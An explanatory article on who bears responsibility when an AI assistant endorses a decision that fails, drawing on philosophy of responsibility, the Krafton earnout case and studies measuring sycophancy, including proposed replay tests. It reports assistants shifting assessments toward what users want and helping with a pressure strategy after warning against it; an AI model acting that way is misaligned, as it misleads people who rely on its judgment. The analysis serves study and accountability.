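# Who is responsible when an AI assistant endorsed a decision that later failed

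## The parties, the kinds of responsibility and an example

People now consult AI assistants, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, about real decisions. Sometimes the assistant endorses a person's plan, the person goes ahead, and the decision turns out badly. Responsibility for the loss may lie with that person, a company behind the assistant, more than one of these parties, or nobody. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied the same problem with human advisers, and much of their work applies here. Unlike a human adviser, an AI assistant is software that has no money and cannot appear in court, and two or more companies are often behind it.

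The lease case is an invented example. A woman who owns a shop wants to open a second one, and the landlord of the new premises wants a five-year lease. She is already inclined to sign, but she describes the plan to the AI assistant in her accounting software and asks whether it is sound. The assistant says yes. She signs, the second shop closes, and she loses $200,000.

She is the *user*, the person who consults the assistant and makes the decision. The software firm is the *deployer*, the organisation that provides an assistant to users, often built on somebody else's model. An employer that gives its staff an assistant is also a deployer. The laboratory that trained the underlying model is the *developer*. OpenAI is both developer and deployer when it offers ChatGPT to the public. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI, cite Microsoft's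 Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, as a case where the developer and deployer were different companies.

Real supply chains can be longer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, describes a few organisations that build the largest models and many others that train those models further or build them into products. A firm that retrains a model before reselling it does some of the developer's work, and an investigator should judge it as a developer for that part of the work.

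The assistant's "yes" was an *endorsement*, a reply that tells the user a particular decision is right or sound. A general account of what to check before signing a commercial lease would have been information. The difference matters in a real dispute, Nippon Life v. OpenAI, which Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon. A year later she wanted to reopen the settlement, but her lawyer refused because she had signed a release. She uploaded the lawyer's letter to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and it answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers, and, according to Nippon's complaint, dozens of court filings followed.

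In that dispute, the party complaining of harm is Nippon, a third party that had to deal with the filings. The shop owner both made the decision and suffered the loss, so any share of fault she bears reduces what she can recover. *Designed to Agree* also points out that agreeing with a user is not in itself a defect, because the user may be right.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks who was responsible for the $200,000 loss may want to know who caused it, who deserves blame, who owes compensation, or whose job it is to prevent a repeat. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished similar senses of responsibility, using a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart on Responsibility* lists his four senses as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. A captain has role responsibility for the ship's safety because of his post, whether or not anything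 goes wrong. The job of preventing a repeat is also a role responsibility. Blame roughly corresponds to moral liability, and compensation to legal liability. Capacity, the ability to understand and direct one's own conduct, is a precondition of blame.

Each of the four kinds of responsibility can fall on a different party. In one version of the lease case, also invented, the shop owner caused the loss because it would not have happened without her signature, but she had checked everything a careful owner would check. The software firm deserves the blame because it knew that its assistant approved almost any plan and advertised it as a business adviser anyway. The firm's insurer pays, though it had no part in the events. The laboratory must prevent a repeat because only it can retrain the model. If the owner had known that her sales were falling and left that out of her question to the assistant,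 much of the blame would move to her.

Arguments go wrong when they shift from one sense of "responsible" to another. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg with showing how often writers on the subject had done this without noticing. In the lease case, someone might argue that she signed, so she is responsible, so she should bear the loss. The first step is about cause and the last is about money, and no reason is given for moving from one to the other. It is a similar mistake to treat the firm's decision to repair its assistant as an admission of fault.

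Ordinary people do separate blame from payment to some extent. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

Gardner complains that Hart and Feinberg made too much of blame and its consequences. He thinks responsibility is basically the ability to answer the question "Why did you do that?", either with a justification or with an excuse. A justification gives reasons that made the act right, all things considered. An excuse concedes that the act was not right and gives good reasons for having been in the state of mind that led to it. The shop owner could justify her decision by saying, "The plan was good on the figures I had." She could excuse it by saying, "The plan was poor, but I had good reason to trust the tool that endorsed it." Whether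 the excuse succeeds depends on what she knew about the tool. The assistant's endorsement matters mostly to the excuse, because if the plan really was good, she can defend signing it without mentioning the assistant.

### Control and knowledge

On the usual view, a person deserves blame for an act if and only if they had enough control over it and were aware, in the relevant way, of what they were doing (*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these two conditions through Hart back to Aristotle.

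The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard notion of control as the power to have done otherwise. The shop owner had this control if she was free to turn down the lease, and nothing suggests she was not. The software firm had it if it could have set up the assistant to ask for more facts, answer more cautiously or decline such questions. The laboratory had it if the training methods available at the time could have produced a model less prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to shift an assessment towards what the user seems to want.

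Knowledge is usually harder to settle. The owner's responsibility depends on whether she knew, or should have known, that the plan was weak or that the assistant's approval was worth little. The firm's depends on whether it knew, or should have known, that customers would ask the assistant about decisions of this size and that its answers were unreliable. The laboratory's depends on whether it knew, or should have known, that its model agreed too readily and that other companies would build advisers on it.

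Responsibility here depends mostly on what a person should have known, as the encyclopedia's standard example shows. John presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him. But suppose a conspicuous sign above the button warned what it did, and he never read it. Most philosophers hold that his ignorance would then be blameworthy and would no longer fully excuse him. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act," something a person does or neglects to do that leaves them ignorant later. An owner who never read the lease has committed one, and so has a firm that never tested its assistant on the questions its customers were likely to ask.

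Philosophers disagree about how far back such blame can reach. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that a benighting act, one that causes a person's later ignorance, is blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong. On that view, a firm that never thought of testing its product might escape blame. Critics reply that this excuses too many people who plainly deserve blame and would let people avoid it by not thinking about what they were doing. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about companies. A firm has the staff and time to ask what its product does, and an excuse that gets stronger the less a firm checks would reward firms for not checking.

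A second disagreement, which matters mainly for the laboratory, is over how specifically a party must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Some philosophers think the party must have believed that an event of just that kind might follow, while others think it enough to have believed that somebody might come to harm. No laboratory foresees a particular shop closing, so on the first view the developer of a general-purpose model will seldom be to blame for any one bad decision. On the second view, a laboratory that knew its model flattered people's plans knew enough to be blamed. Writers on the subject usually ask what the party could reasonably have foreseen rather than what it did foresee, but that doesn't settle how specific the foresight must be.

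### A bad outcome and a bad decision

Control and knowledge both concern the moment of signing. The shop's later closure does not prove that signing was a mistake.

Suppose that, given everything the owner could have known, the second shop had a 70% chance of earning her $300,000 over the lease and a 30% chance of losing her $200,000 (the figures are invented). The average result is 0.7 × $300,000 − 0.3 × $200,000, a gain of $150,000. If she could survive the loss, signing was a good bet, even though three in ten owners who make that bet will lose money. If the chances were reversed, the average would be 0.3 × $300,000 − 0.7 × $200,000, a loss of $50,000. Signing would then be a bad bet, but three in ten owners who made it would still profit and appear to have decided well.

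The closure is still some evidence that the bet was bad. Someone who knew only that the shop had failed, and who had thought the two bets equally likely beforehand, should put the chance that it was the bad bet at 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3), or 70%. Faulting her on that basis would carry a 30% chance of blaming her for a good decision. An investigator who can see what she knew at the time can judge the bet much better by estimating the chances as they stood then, after which the closure adds little. Experiments on outcome bias confirm that people find it hard to set a known outcome aside.

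The same reasoning applies to the endorsement. Whether "yes" was a good answer depends on whether the lease was a good bet, not on whether the shop later closed. Bad advice that happens to work out produces no complaints, so a firm that learns about its assistant only from customers who lost money will have a distorted picture of its performance.

People have long disagreed about how much the outcome should count towards blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman holds that consequences, even foreseen ones, add nothing to the blame a person earns by deciding to do wrong. Others think that a careless driver who hits a child deserves more blame than an equally careless one who gets home safely. Compensation does depend on the outcome, because negligence, the part of the law that deals with carelessness,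 requires damage as well as a failure of care. If the shop had prospered, the owner would have had nothing to claim, however bad the advice.

### Tracing the assistant's part to people and companies

Under English and American law, an AI system is not a person and cannot be at fault, be sued or pay, so saying that the assistant got it wrong does not establish who is legally responsible. Whether an assistant could deserve moral blame is a separate question, which belongs with the division of shares. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology, starts from the same legal premise in its July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms, as the law firm Freshfields notes. In the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group, describes one consequence. An employer can be liable for an employee's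 wrongs even when the employer did nothing wrong, but nobody can be liable in that way for an AI system, because there is no person whose wrong it would be. If an employee uses an assistant carelessly, the ordinary rule applies and the employer may have to pay.

Several American states deny AI legal personhood by statute. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that Idaho was the first, with a law that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee also have bans, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which opposes them. It argues that an advanced agent acting on its own might do harm for which no person or company was clearly negligent, and that legal status might then give the agent a reason to obey the law. This concern applies less to the lease case, where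 the software only answered a question and a person signed. The commentary also concludes that personhood is probably not warranted for today's language models.

Argentina has gone furthest the other way, with a government bill for companies run by AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reported in July that even the draft's most autonomous format required a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) describes the original text as less strict, and reports that in August the governing bloc announced a change requiring a person or a company to answer for every automated company. The proposal was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color's *Milei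 y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that it would create a laboratory of impunity.

So an investigator has to describe anything the assistant contributed to the lease in terms of what people did or failed to do. The "yes" resulted from how the laboratory trained the assistant, how the firm set it up and sold it, and how the owner worded her question. The investigator may also find no one at fault, in which case the owner will normally bear the loss.

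The investigator starts with the record of what the owner asked and what the assistant answered, because every later judgment about what each party knew depends on it. The next step is to test whether the assistant's agreement carried any information and whether it changed her decision. The investigator can then judge the owner's reliance on the assistant, followed by the firm and the laboratory. It makes sense to divide responsibility into shares only after these judgments, and then to check the shares against the mistakes people are known to make when they blame. Preventing a repeat requires a separate review that does not look for a culprit, and records good enough for the next investigator to trace who did what.

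## Reading the record of what was asked and answered

The record of an exchange with an assistant includes the conversation and anything else that shows what the user knew and did, such as emails, accounts, drafts and messages to colleagues. An investigator should first put these in chronological order. In the lease case, the assistant's "yes" matters much less if the shop owner had paid the landlord a deposit before she asked.

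The first thing to establish is what she already leaned towards. Sometimes this is clear from how she worded the question. "Is this lease sound?" is fairly neutral, but from "I've found the perfect place, this makes sense, doesn't it?" the assistant can tell which answer she hopes for. What she wrote to other people beforehand is often better evidence, since she may have told her sister plainly what she only hinted at to the assistant.

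The investigator next looks at the facts the owner gave and the facts she left out. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes, as one safeguard, that an assistant should separate what the user asserts from what the record shows, and an investigator can do the same afterwards. Suppose the owner wrote that her sales were growing, but her books show three falling quarters in a row. Either she misled the assistant or she misread her own business, and those are different faults. But this assistant was part of her accounting software. If the software firm had given it access to her books, the true figures were available to it, so her mistake counts less against her and more against the firm. The investigator therefore has to find out what the assistant could see as well as what she typed.

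The assistant's first answer deserves close attention because it came before the user could argue. If a later answer differs, the investigator looks at what came in between. A new fact is a good reason to change an assessment. For example, if the owner had added that the landlord would let her leave after two years, a doubtful lease might have become a reasonable one. If she only repeated that she loved the premises, nothing relevant had changed. The investigator needs to read the whole conversation because, according to the Stanford post, a system can handle a single question well and still drift towards the user's view as the exchange gets longer.

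Besides the conversation, a reader needs to know what other advice the user had, perhaps from an accountant or a colleague, and what she then did. She may not have done what the assistant endorsed. If the assistant approved the lease on condition that she could leave early, and she signed without that condition, she did not follow its advice.

### How far a reply went

*Designed to Agree* also offers a scale for the replies themselves, in four stages:

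1. The system fits an explanation to the facts the user has supplied.
2. It applies the law to the user's circumstances and tells them how a rule bears on their case.
3. It changes its assessment because of the conclusion the user wants.
4. It recommends an action or produces a legal document.

The post places the line between legal information and legal advice at stage two and sycophancy at stage three. It identifies both stages in ChatGPT's answer to Graciela Dela Torre about her lawyer's letter.

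The scale works outside law if "the law" is replaced with whatever standard the decision has to meet, such as what rent a shop can afford or which medicines are safe together. An endorsement is then at least a stage-two reply, because it judges the user's own case. Three invented replies to the shop owner show the differences. In each example, the rent is $6,000 a month, she forecasts sales of $40,000 a month, and she has told the assistant she is keen to sign.

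In the first reply, the assistant tells her that five years at this rent commits her to $360,000, and advises her to check whether she can leave early and whether the landlord wants a personal guarantee. At this point, stage one, the assistant has used her numbers and left the judgment to her.

In the second, the assistant endorses the lease (stage two) by telling her that rent would take 15% of her forecast sales, that a shop like hers can afford this, and that the lease is sound.

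Before the third reply, the assistant had told her that her forecast looked high for a new shop and that the lease was risky. She answered that she had wanted a shop on that street for years. In the third reply, the assistant says that her commitment changes its assessment and that the lease is sound, and it attaches a letter accepting the landlord's terms. The changed verdict is stage three and the letter is stage four.

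An investigator can tell that the third reply is sycophantic only by comparing it with the earlier answer, because a sycophantic "yes" and an honest one may use identical words. The second reply might be sycophantic too, but the record can't show this. To find out, the investigator would have to ask the question again without revealing which answer the owner wanted.

A weakness of the scale is that stages one, two and four measure how far a reply went towards action, while stage three concerns why the assessment came out as it did. A reply can therefore reach stage four without passing through stage three, as when an assistant recommends signing a lease that really is good. The Stanford post partly acknowledges this, noting that drafting Dela Torre's court motion would have been unauthorised legal practice with or without the flattery. It is safer to record separately how far each reply went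 towards action and whether its assessment shifted towards what the user wanted.

### *Fortis v. Krafton*

A Delaware court has closely examined a record of this kind. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more depending on later results, an arrangement called an earnout. The contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of the studio, and Krafton could dismiss them only for a short list of serious causes. In July 2025, weeks before the planned early release of the studio's game *Subnautica 2*, Krafton dismissed all three. The former shareholders sued through a representative, Fortis Advisors. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Court of Chancery, 16 March 2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will pieced together the weeks before the dismissals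 from internal messages, testimony and the surviving answers that ChatGPT gave to Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim.

Kim's leaning is easy to establish. In May, Krafton's finance staff forecast an earnout of $191.8 million in their base case and $242.2 million in their best case, while Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. On 1 June, Kim complained to Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, that the contract was a bad deal and that Krafton kept being made a fool of.

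Kim also had other advice, which went against him. Park replied that the game was not in such bad shape, so its readiness would be debatable in court. On 2 June she warned that Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout if the game met its sales goal, even after a dismissal with cause, and that it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, attribute this warning to Krafton's legal team, but the message that the judge quotes is Park's. A lawyer's warning would count more heavily against Kim, so there is good reason to check the original message.

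Kim then turned to ChatGPT. "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out," he told Park, adding that Krafton could only be "dragged around" under such a contract. The words "now" and "starts to" suggest that earlier answers had been more hopeful. If so, the assistant became less agreeable as Kim kept asking, whereas the usual worry is that it becomes more so. Kim deleted the chat, so his wording is the only evidence of this change.

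After that discouraging answer, Kim followed ChatGPT's suggestion to set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked the chatbot what to do if no deal came, and it wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which he passed to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy. It advised Krafton to present the dispute to the public as being about quality and fans' trust, secure the rights to publish the game, prepare materials for a legal defence, offer key staff reasons to stay, and combine hard and soft pressure.

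Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month, and that three of them matched specific things it did. It posted a message on the studio's own websites falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to return to the game. It locked the studio out of Steam, the online store where it planned to sell the game. Its lawyers sent the founders a letter of demands, and staff collected material about Cleveland's film projects. On 27 June Yoon suggested that a takeover might be easier than further talks, and Kim answered, "Set a date."

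A match between advice and conduct does not prove that the advice caused the conduct. Yoon had already circulated a draft announcement to fans on 4 June, and the opinion dates the strategy only to about the same time. Some of the plan may have come from Krafton's own staff.

On the four-stage scale, ChatGPT's first known answer was at stage two, an assessment of Kim's own contract, and the strategy was at stage four. Whether stage three came in between is much less clear, because Kim had asked a different question. A system can say that a payment is hard to cancel, and later answer a question about what to do if talks fail, without changing its view of the contract. The law firm Potomac Law considers the episode typical of chatbots, which may advise a user not to try something and still suggest ways of doing it. The summary that the judge quotes contains no new warning about the earnout,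 although it advises seeking outside consultation. The assistant may have been candid about the goal and then helped with it anyway, which for an investigator is a separate fault from sycophancy, if it is a fault.

### What the record proved

In the dismissal letters, Krafton's only reason for firing the three executives was that they intended to release the game too early. During the lawsuit, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly stepped back from their jobs and that all three executives had downloaded large amounts of company data. The judge found that Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. The downloads were wrong, but the executives made them to protect the studio's work, and the contract required an intentional act of dishonesty.

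Kim's motive mattered most when the court considered the downloads as grounds for dismissal. Krafton had learned of the downloads only after the dismissals, so it also had to prove that it would have dismissed the executives for them alone. Will did not believe Krafton's witnesses on this point. Given the forecasts, Park's warning, Project X and Kim's complaint about the contract, Will concluded that Krafton had wanted to escape the payment and had looked for a pretext.

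ChatGPT's answers were part of that evidence, and probably not the strongest part. An assistant's text is evidence of a user's motive only so far as the user asked for the text, passed it on or acted on it. Kim did all three with the strategy, but his own messages to Park show more directly what he wanted. As Dhanawade and colleagues point out, the court relied on the exchanges as evidence of pretext and set no new legal standard for the use of AI.

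ChatGPT's involvement did not excuse anyone either. The judge considered no defence based on its advice, and such a defence would have been weak, because a company can break a contract without meaning to. A moral excuse would also be weak. Kim would have to argue that he had good reason to trust ChatGPT, even though a senior colleague had warned him and ChatGPT's own answer had been discouraging. The case gives little guidance on negligence claims, where reasonable reliance on advice can matter. The court also had no occasion to consider OpenAI's share of the responsibility, because OpenAI was not a party.

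The court held Krafton in breach, reinstated Gill, extended the earnout period by 258 days and left any money damages to a second phase. A few days later the studio's side accused Krafton of defying the ruling by leaking a release date to the press, according to Bloomberg Law's *Subnautica Developers Say Krafton Press Leak Defied Court Ruling* (2026). The parties then settled, and Fortis withdrew the suit on 30 June, according to Inven Global's *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds*. The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses after CEO who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that everyone at the studio will receive a share of the payout, Gill is leaving, and the damages phase will not go ahead. So no court will decide in this case how much Krafton's conduct cost the sellers, or what to infer from the deleted chats.

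### What a record leaves out

Those chats show that a record can look complete and still lack the questions behind the answers. Potomac Law explains that ChatGPT's answers survived because Kim had pasted them into messages to colleagues. When Fortis asked for Kim's original questions, Krafton replied that they no longer existed. Yoon confirmed at trial that Kim had sent him recommendations from the chatbot, according to GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he "actually searched on ChatGPT" for "faster answers"*.

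Kim had deleted both the 2 June chat and the one about the no-deal strategy, but kept others from around the same time. PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2 mess* reports that lawyers for the studio's former leaders pointed this out during testimony. Kim testified that he had removed chats containing confidential information so that OpenAI could not train on them. That is possible, but the chats with the most confidential information would also have been the most damaging, so the deletions fit a wish to hide damaging evidence equally well. The other side also came under suspicion. Potomac Law reports that on the day of the dismissals Cleveland suggested to McGuire and Gill that they check their company ChatGPT accounts for anything incriminating.

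Without the questions, nobody can tell which facts Kim gave ChatGPT, whether he quoted the contract to it, or how hard he pushed. So an investigator can say a lot about Kim's motive but very little about whether ChatGPT changed its answers to suit it. Conversely, a complete chat without the surrounding messages may show exactly how the assistant's answers changed but leave the user's reasons unclear.

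Even a complete transcript of a conversation may omit the instructions the assistant was following. A deployer normally gives its assistant a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not see, and users can often add their own. If the software firm had told its assistant to encourage customers who wanted to expand, the shop owner's screenshots would not show it. She might also have asked the assistant months earlier to keep its answers short and positive, then forgotten. The investigator needs both sets of instructions before blaming the model for its tone.

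Spoken conversations are harder still. If the software kept a transcript, it may contain misheard words, and it will lack the tone of voice that showed the assistant what the owner was hoping for. If there is no transcript, the investigator has only the owner's memory, and after losing $200,000 she may sincerely remember "that could work" as "yes". A note or text message she wrote straight after the conversation is better evidence than her recollection a year later.

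Finally, some users will write with a later reader in mind. Potomac Law suggests that company lawyers tell their leaders to imagine having to testify about their chat logs. An executive who does this may think more carefully. Another may stage a consultation, listing the risks for show and asking the assistant to confirm a decision already made. A staged consultation is likely to take place after the executive has transferred money or sent a letter, and to ask for reasons on only one side. Its tone may also differ from what the same person was writing elsewhere that week. Kim's complaints to Park are persuasive partly because he does not seem to have written them for a judge.

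## Testing whether the agreement was informative and whether it changed the decision

Once the record shows that the assistant endorsed the lease, the investigator has to find out whether its approval was any evidence that the lease was sound, and whether the shop owner would have signed without it. These questions are separate because an assistant that approves everything can still persuade a hesitant owner to sign, and a careful adviser's approval may not affect the decision of an owner who has already paid the deposit.

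### What a "yes" is worth

A yes is evidence for a plan only if the assistant says yes more often to sound plans than to unsound ones. Statisticians measure this with the *likelihood ratio*:

P(yes | sound plan) ÷ P(yes | unsound plan)

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a yes from the assistant if the plan is sound, divided by the chance of a yes if it is unsound. If the ratio is 1, the yes carries no information. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more a yes should raise someone's confidence in the plan.

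Suppose that 60 of every 100 plans like the owner's are sound, and that the assistant approves 95% of the sound plans and 80% of the unsound ones (all figures here are invented). It then approves 57 sound plans and 32 unsound ones, so its approval raises the chance that her plan is sound from 60% to 64% (57 out of 89). A human reviewer who approves 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the unsound ones would approve 54 and 12, so the reviewer's approval would raise the chance to 82% (54 out of 66). The likelihood ratios are about 1.2 for the assistant and 3 for the reviewer.

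The assistant approves slightly more of the sound plans than the reviewer does, but its yes is weaker evidence because it also approves most of the unsound ones. A customer who sees only the 95% could easily think it the better adviser. The assistant's rare no is much stronger evidence than its yes. It rejects 3 of the 60 sound plans and 8 of the 40 unsound ones, so a plan it rejects has only a 27% chance of being sound. An owner who signed after a no would have ignored that stronger evidence.

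Real assistants vary widely on this measure. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked seven language models and 1,201 people to advise on twelve investments. The models endorsed safe investments, such as an index fund, 44.1% of the time, risky ones 0.5% of the time and fraudulent ones never. People endorsed safe investments 78.3% of the time, risky ones 41.1% and fraudulent ones about 14%. An endorsement from one of these models was therefore much stronger evidence than one from a person, although the models did not endorse more than half of the safe investments. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found a similar pattern in academic reviewing when it compared a model's recommendations on 230 papers with the decisions of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The conference had accepted all 44 papers that the model recommended accepting, so a positive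 recommendation was strong evidence of the conference's decision. A negative one was weak evidence, because the conference had also accepted 63 papers that the model would have rejected.

An assistant's agreement is far less informative in personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models affirmed their conduct in 51% of cases. Even if the models had affirmed every writer who was in the right, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 ÷ 0.51, or about 2.

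Much of a lease decision is arithmetic, as with an investment, but a lease lacks the obvious warning signs of a fraud, and an owner may want a particular shop as badly as people want to win a quarrel. An investigator therefore can't borrow a ratio from studies of fraudulent investments or quarrels and has to test the assistant itself.

The direct test is to collect a few dozen old leases, put each to the assistant in the words an owner would use, and count how many sound and unsound ones it endorses. Someone who does not know how the shops fared needs to sort the leases, using only the facts available at signing. Sorting them by whether the shop survived would distort the result, because some good bets fail and some bad ones pay off. If, as in the earlier example, good bets succeed 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, and the collection holds equal numbers of each, the reviewer would have said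 yes to 72% of the shops that survived and 48% of those that closed. The ratio between those rates is 1.5, but the reviewer's real ratio, between good bets and bad ones, is 3.

### The replay test

A collection of old leases gives a general ratio. An investigator can examine the answer this owner got by putting the owner's question to the assistant again. Stanford Law School's post on the Dela Torre dispute proposes that developers test a model for "preference sensitivity" before releasing it, and the test works equally well after a loss. In the lease case, it would go as follows.

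1. Rebuild the original conditions: the same version of the model, the same standing instructions, the same documents and the same way of reaching it.
2. Write three versions of the question with identical facts. In one the owner hopes for a yes, in another she gives no hint, and in the last she hopes for a no.
3. Put each version to the assistant many times, in a fresh conversation each time, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.
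4. Give the replies to someone who does not know which version produced which, and have that person score them by rules fixed in advance. The Stanford post would compare the conclusion, the confidence, the authorities cited, the treatment of opposing points and the recommended action. It counts a refusal as an answer, so the scorer needs a category for refusals.
5. Change one fact that ought to matter and run the question again. In the Dela Torre dispute the post would suppose that she had never signed the release. For the lease, the investigator could double the rent.
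6. Replay the whole conversation as well as the single question, in case the assistant's answers drifted as it went on.

According to the post, an assistant that disagrees by default is no better than one that agrees by default. A low number of endorsements therefore doesn't by itself show that an assistant is good. A good assistant should change its answer when an important fact changes, but not when only the user's wishes do.

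In a hypothetical test, the investigator runs each version 20 times. The assistant endorses the lease 18 times when the owner hopes for a yes, 9 times when she gives no hint and 4 times when she hopes for a no. The facts are the same in every version, so her apparent wish probably explains the difference. The investigator then keeps the hopeful wording but doubles the rent from $6,000 to $12,000 a month, or 30% of her forecast sales. The assistant still endorses the lease 15 times. If the original lease was sound and the doubled rent made it unsound, the likelihood ratio for a hopeful question is 18 ÷ 15, or 1.2, which is as poor as the ratio for the assistant in the first example.

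The assistant might have endorsed the lease even if the owner had not seemed hopeful. It did so in 9 of the 20 neutral runs, which gave no hint of what she wanted, so her apparent hope accounts for about half of the 18 endorsements in the hopeful runs. Nobody can tell whether the endorsement she actually received depended on it.

Another set of runs, with neutral wording and the doubled rent, would be useful. If the endorsements fell from 9 to 1, the assistant could tell a good lease from a bad one when a user's hopes didn't sway it. If they stayed at 8 or 9, it could not judge leases at all, and removing its sycophancy would not have helped her. A firm that sold the assistant as a business adviser would bear some responsibility in either case, but it would have a different problem to fix.

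### What can spoil a replay

If the owner's wishes made no difference, a gap as wide as 18 against 9 would still appear by chance in about 6 of every 1,000 such tests. If the rent made no difference, a gap as wide as 18 against 15 would appear in about 4 of every 10. Twenty runs of each version are therefore enough to show that the owner's wishes mattered, but too few to show whether the rent did. With 100 runs of each version, a gap as wide as 90% against 75% would appear by chance in fewer than 1 test in 100.

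A more serious problem is that the investigator may be testing a different model. Developers replace their models often, and by the time a shop has failed, the version that endorsed the lease may be gone. A good or bad result from its successor doesn't establish how the old version would have performed.

An investigator who replays a conversation through a different route from the one the user took may also find the model more or less sycophantic than it was for the user. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through their public websites and through their APIs, the direct connections that programmers use. The websites generally gave more sycophantic answers. One large exception came from a test in which the researchers described a quarrel first from one side and then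 from the other. DeepSeek told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 82.3% of cases through its API, but in only 43% on its website.

That two-sided test is also useful on its own, provided only one side can be right. Someone could give ChatGPT the letter that Dela Torre's lawyer wrote and ask, as the lawyer, whether the client was being unreasonable. If the answer favored the lawyer as readily as the earlier one had favored Dela Torre, ChatGPT's support for her was very weak evidence that she was right. The test works less well for a lease, because a good lease can suit both the owner and the landlord.

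The documents an assistant sees can matter as much as the wording of the question. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested models that decided whether to approve a case after seeing three past cases. Changing the past cases' recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 31 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model and the policies it was applying. If the accounting software had shown its assistant records of other customers' successful expansions, a replay without those records would be a different test. The model's settings matter too. In the same paper, when the model saw no past cases, average approval fell from 54.4% to 25.0% if it reasoned at length before answering.

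Investigators can easily overlook the assistant's memory. Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, so the owner's copy may have had months of notes about how much she wanted the shop, while the investigator's copy would have none about her, or would have notes about the investigator. The hidden instructions described earlier cause the same problem. The software firm is usually the only party that can restore all these conditions, but it also has the most to lose from the result. A sensible arrangement is for the firm to run the replay while someone independent chooses the wording and scores the replies.

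Even a perfect replay shows only how the assistant tends to respond when someone wants a yes. Contrary to Powdthavee's expectation, investors' enthusiasm did not weaken the models' warnings about fraud, which averaged 4.64 on a scale from 0 to 5 for enthusiastic investors and 4.57 for neutral ones. When the investor pressed the point in a second message, however, warnings from the older model GPT-4o mini fell by 2.33 points, while those from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. An investigator who assumed that AI is sycophantic without running a replay would have been wrong about most of those models, and replaying only the opening question would have missed the fault in GPT-4o mini.

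### Whether agreement moves people

The replay tests the assistant, but a worthless answer does no harm to someone who ignores it. Several experiments have examined whether people do take notice, and their results look contradictory at first.

Of these studies, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) covers the widest range of decisions. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to split money between savings and shares, or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, to talk to an ordinary AI assistant for a few minutes, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

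The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, in that an average of 62% of the considerations it raised favoured what the person was already inclined to do. Yet the chats moved people away from their leanings. Among people who had no chat, those leaning in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). Chatting with the ordinary assistant narrowed that gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

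Their explanation is that the assistant flattered people but also told them things they had not considered. In tasks with a right answer, people who had talked to it made smaller errors. Sycophancy still had an effect. When the assistant was instructed to flatter, the gap was about the same as with no chat, because the extra agreement cancelled the benefit of the information.

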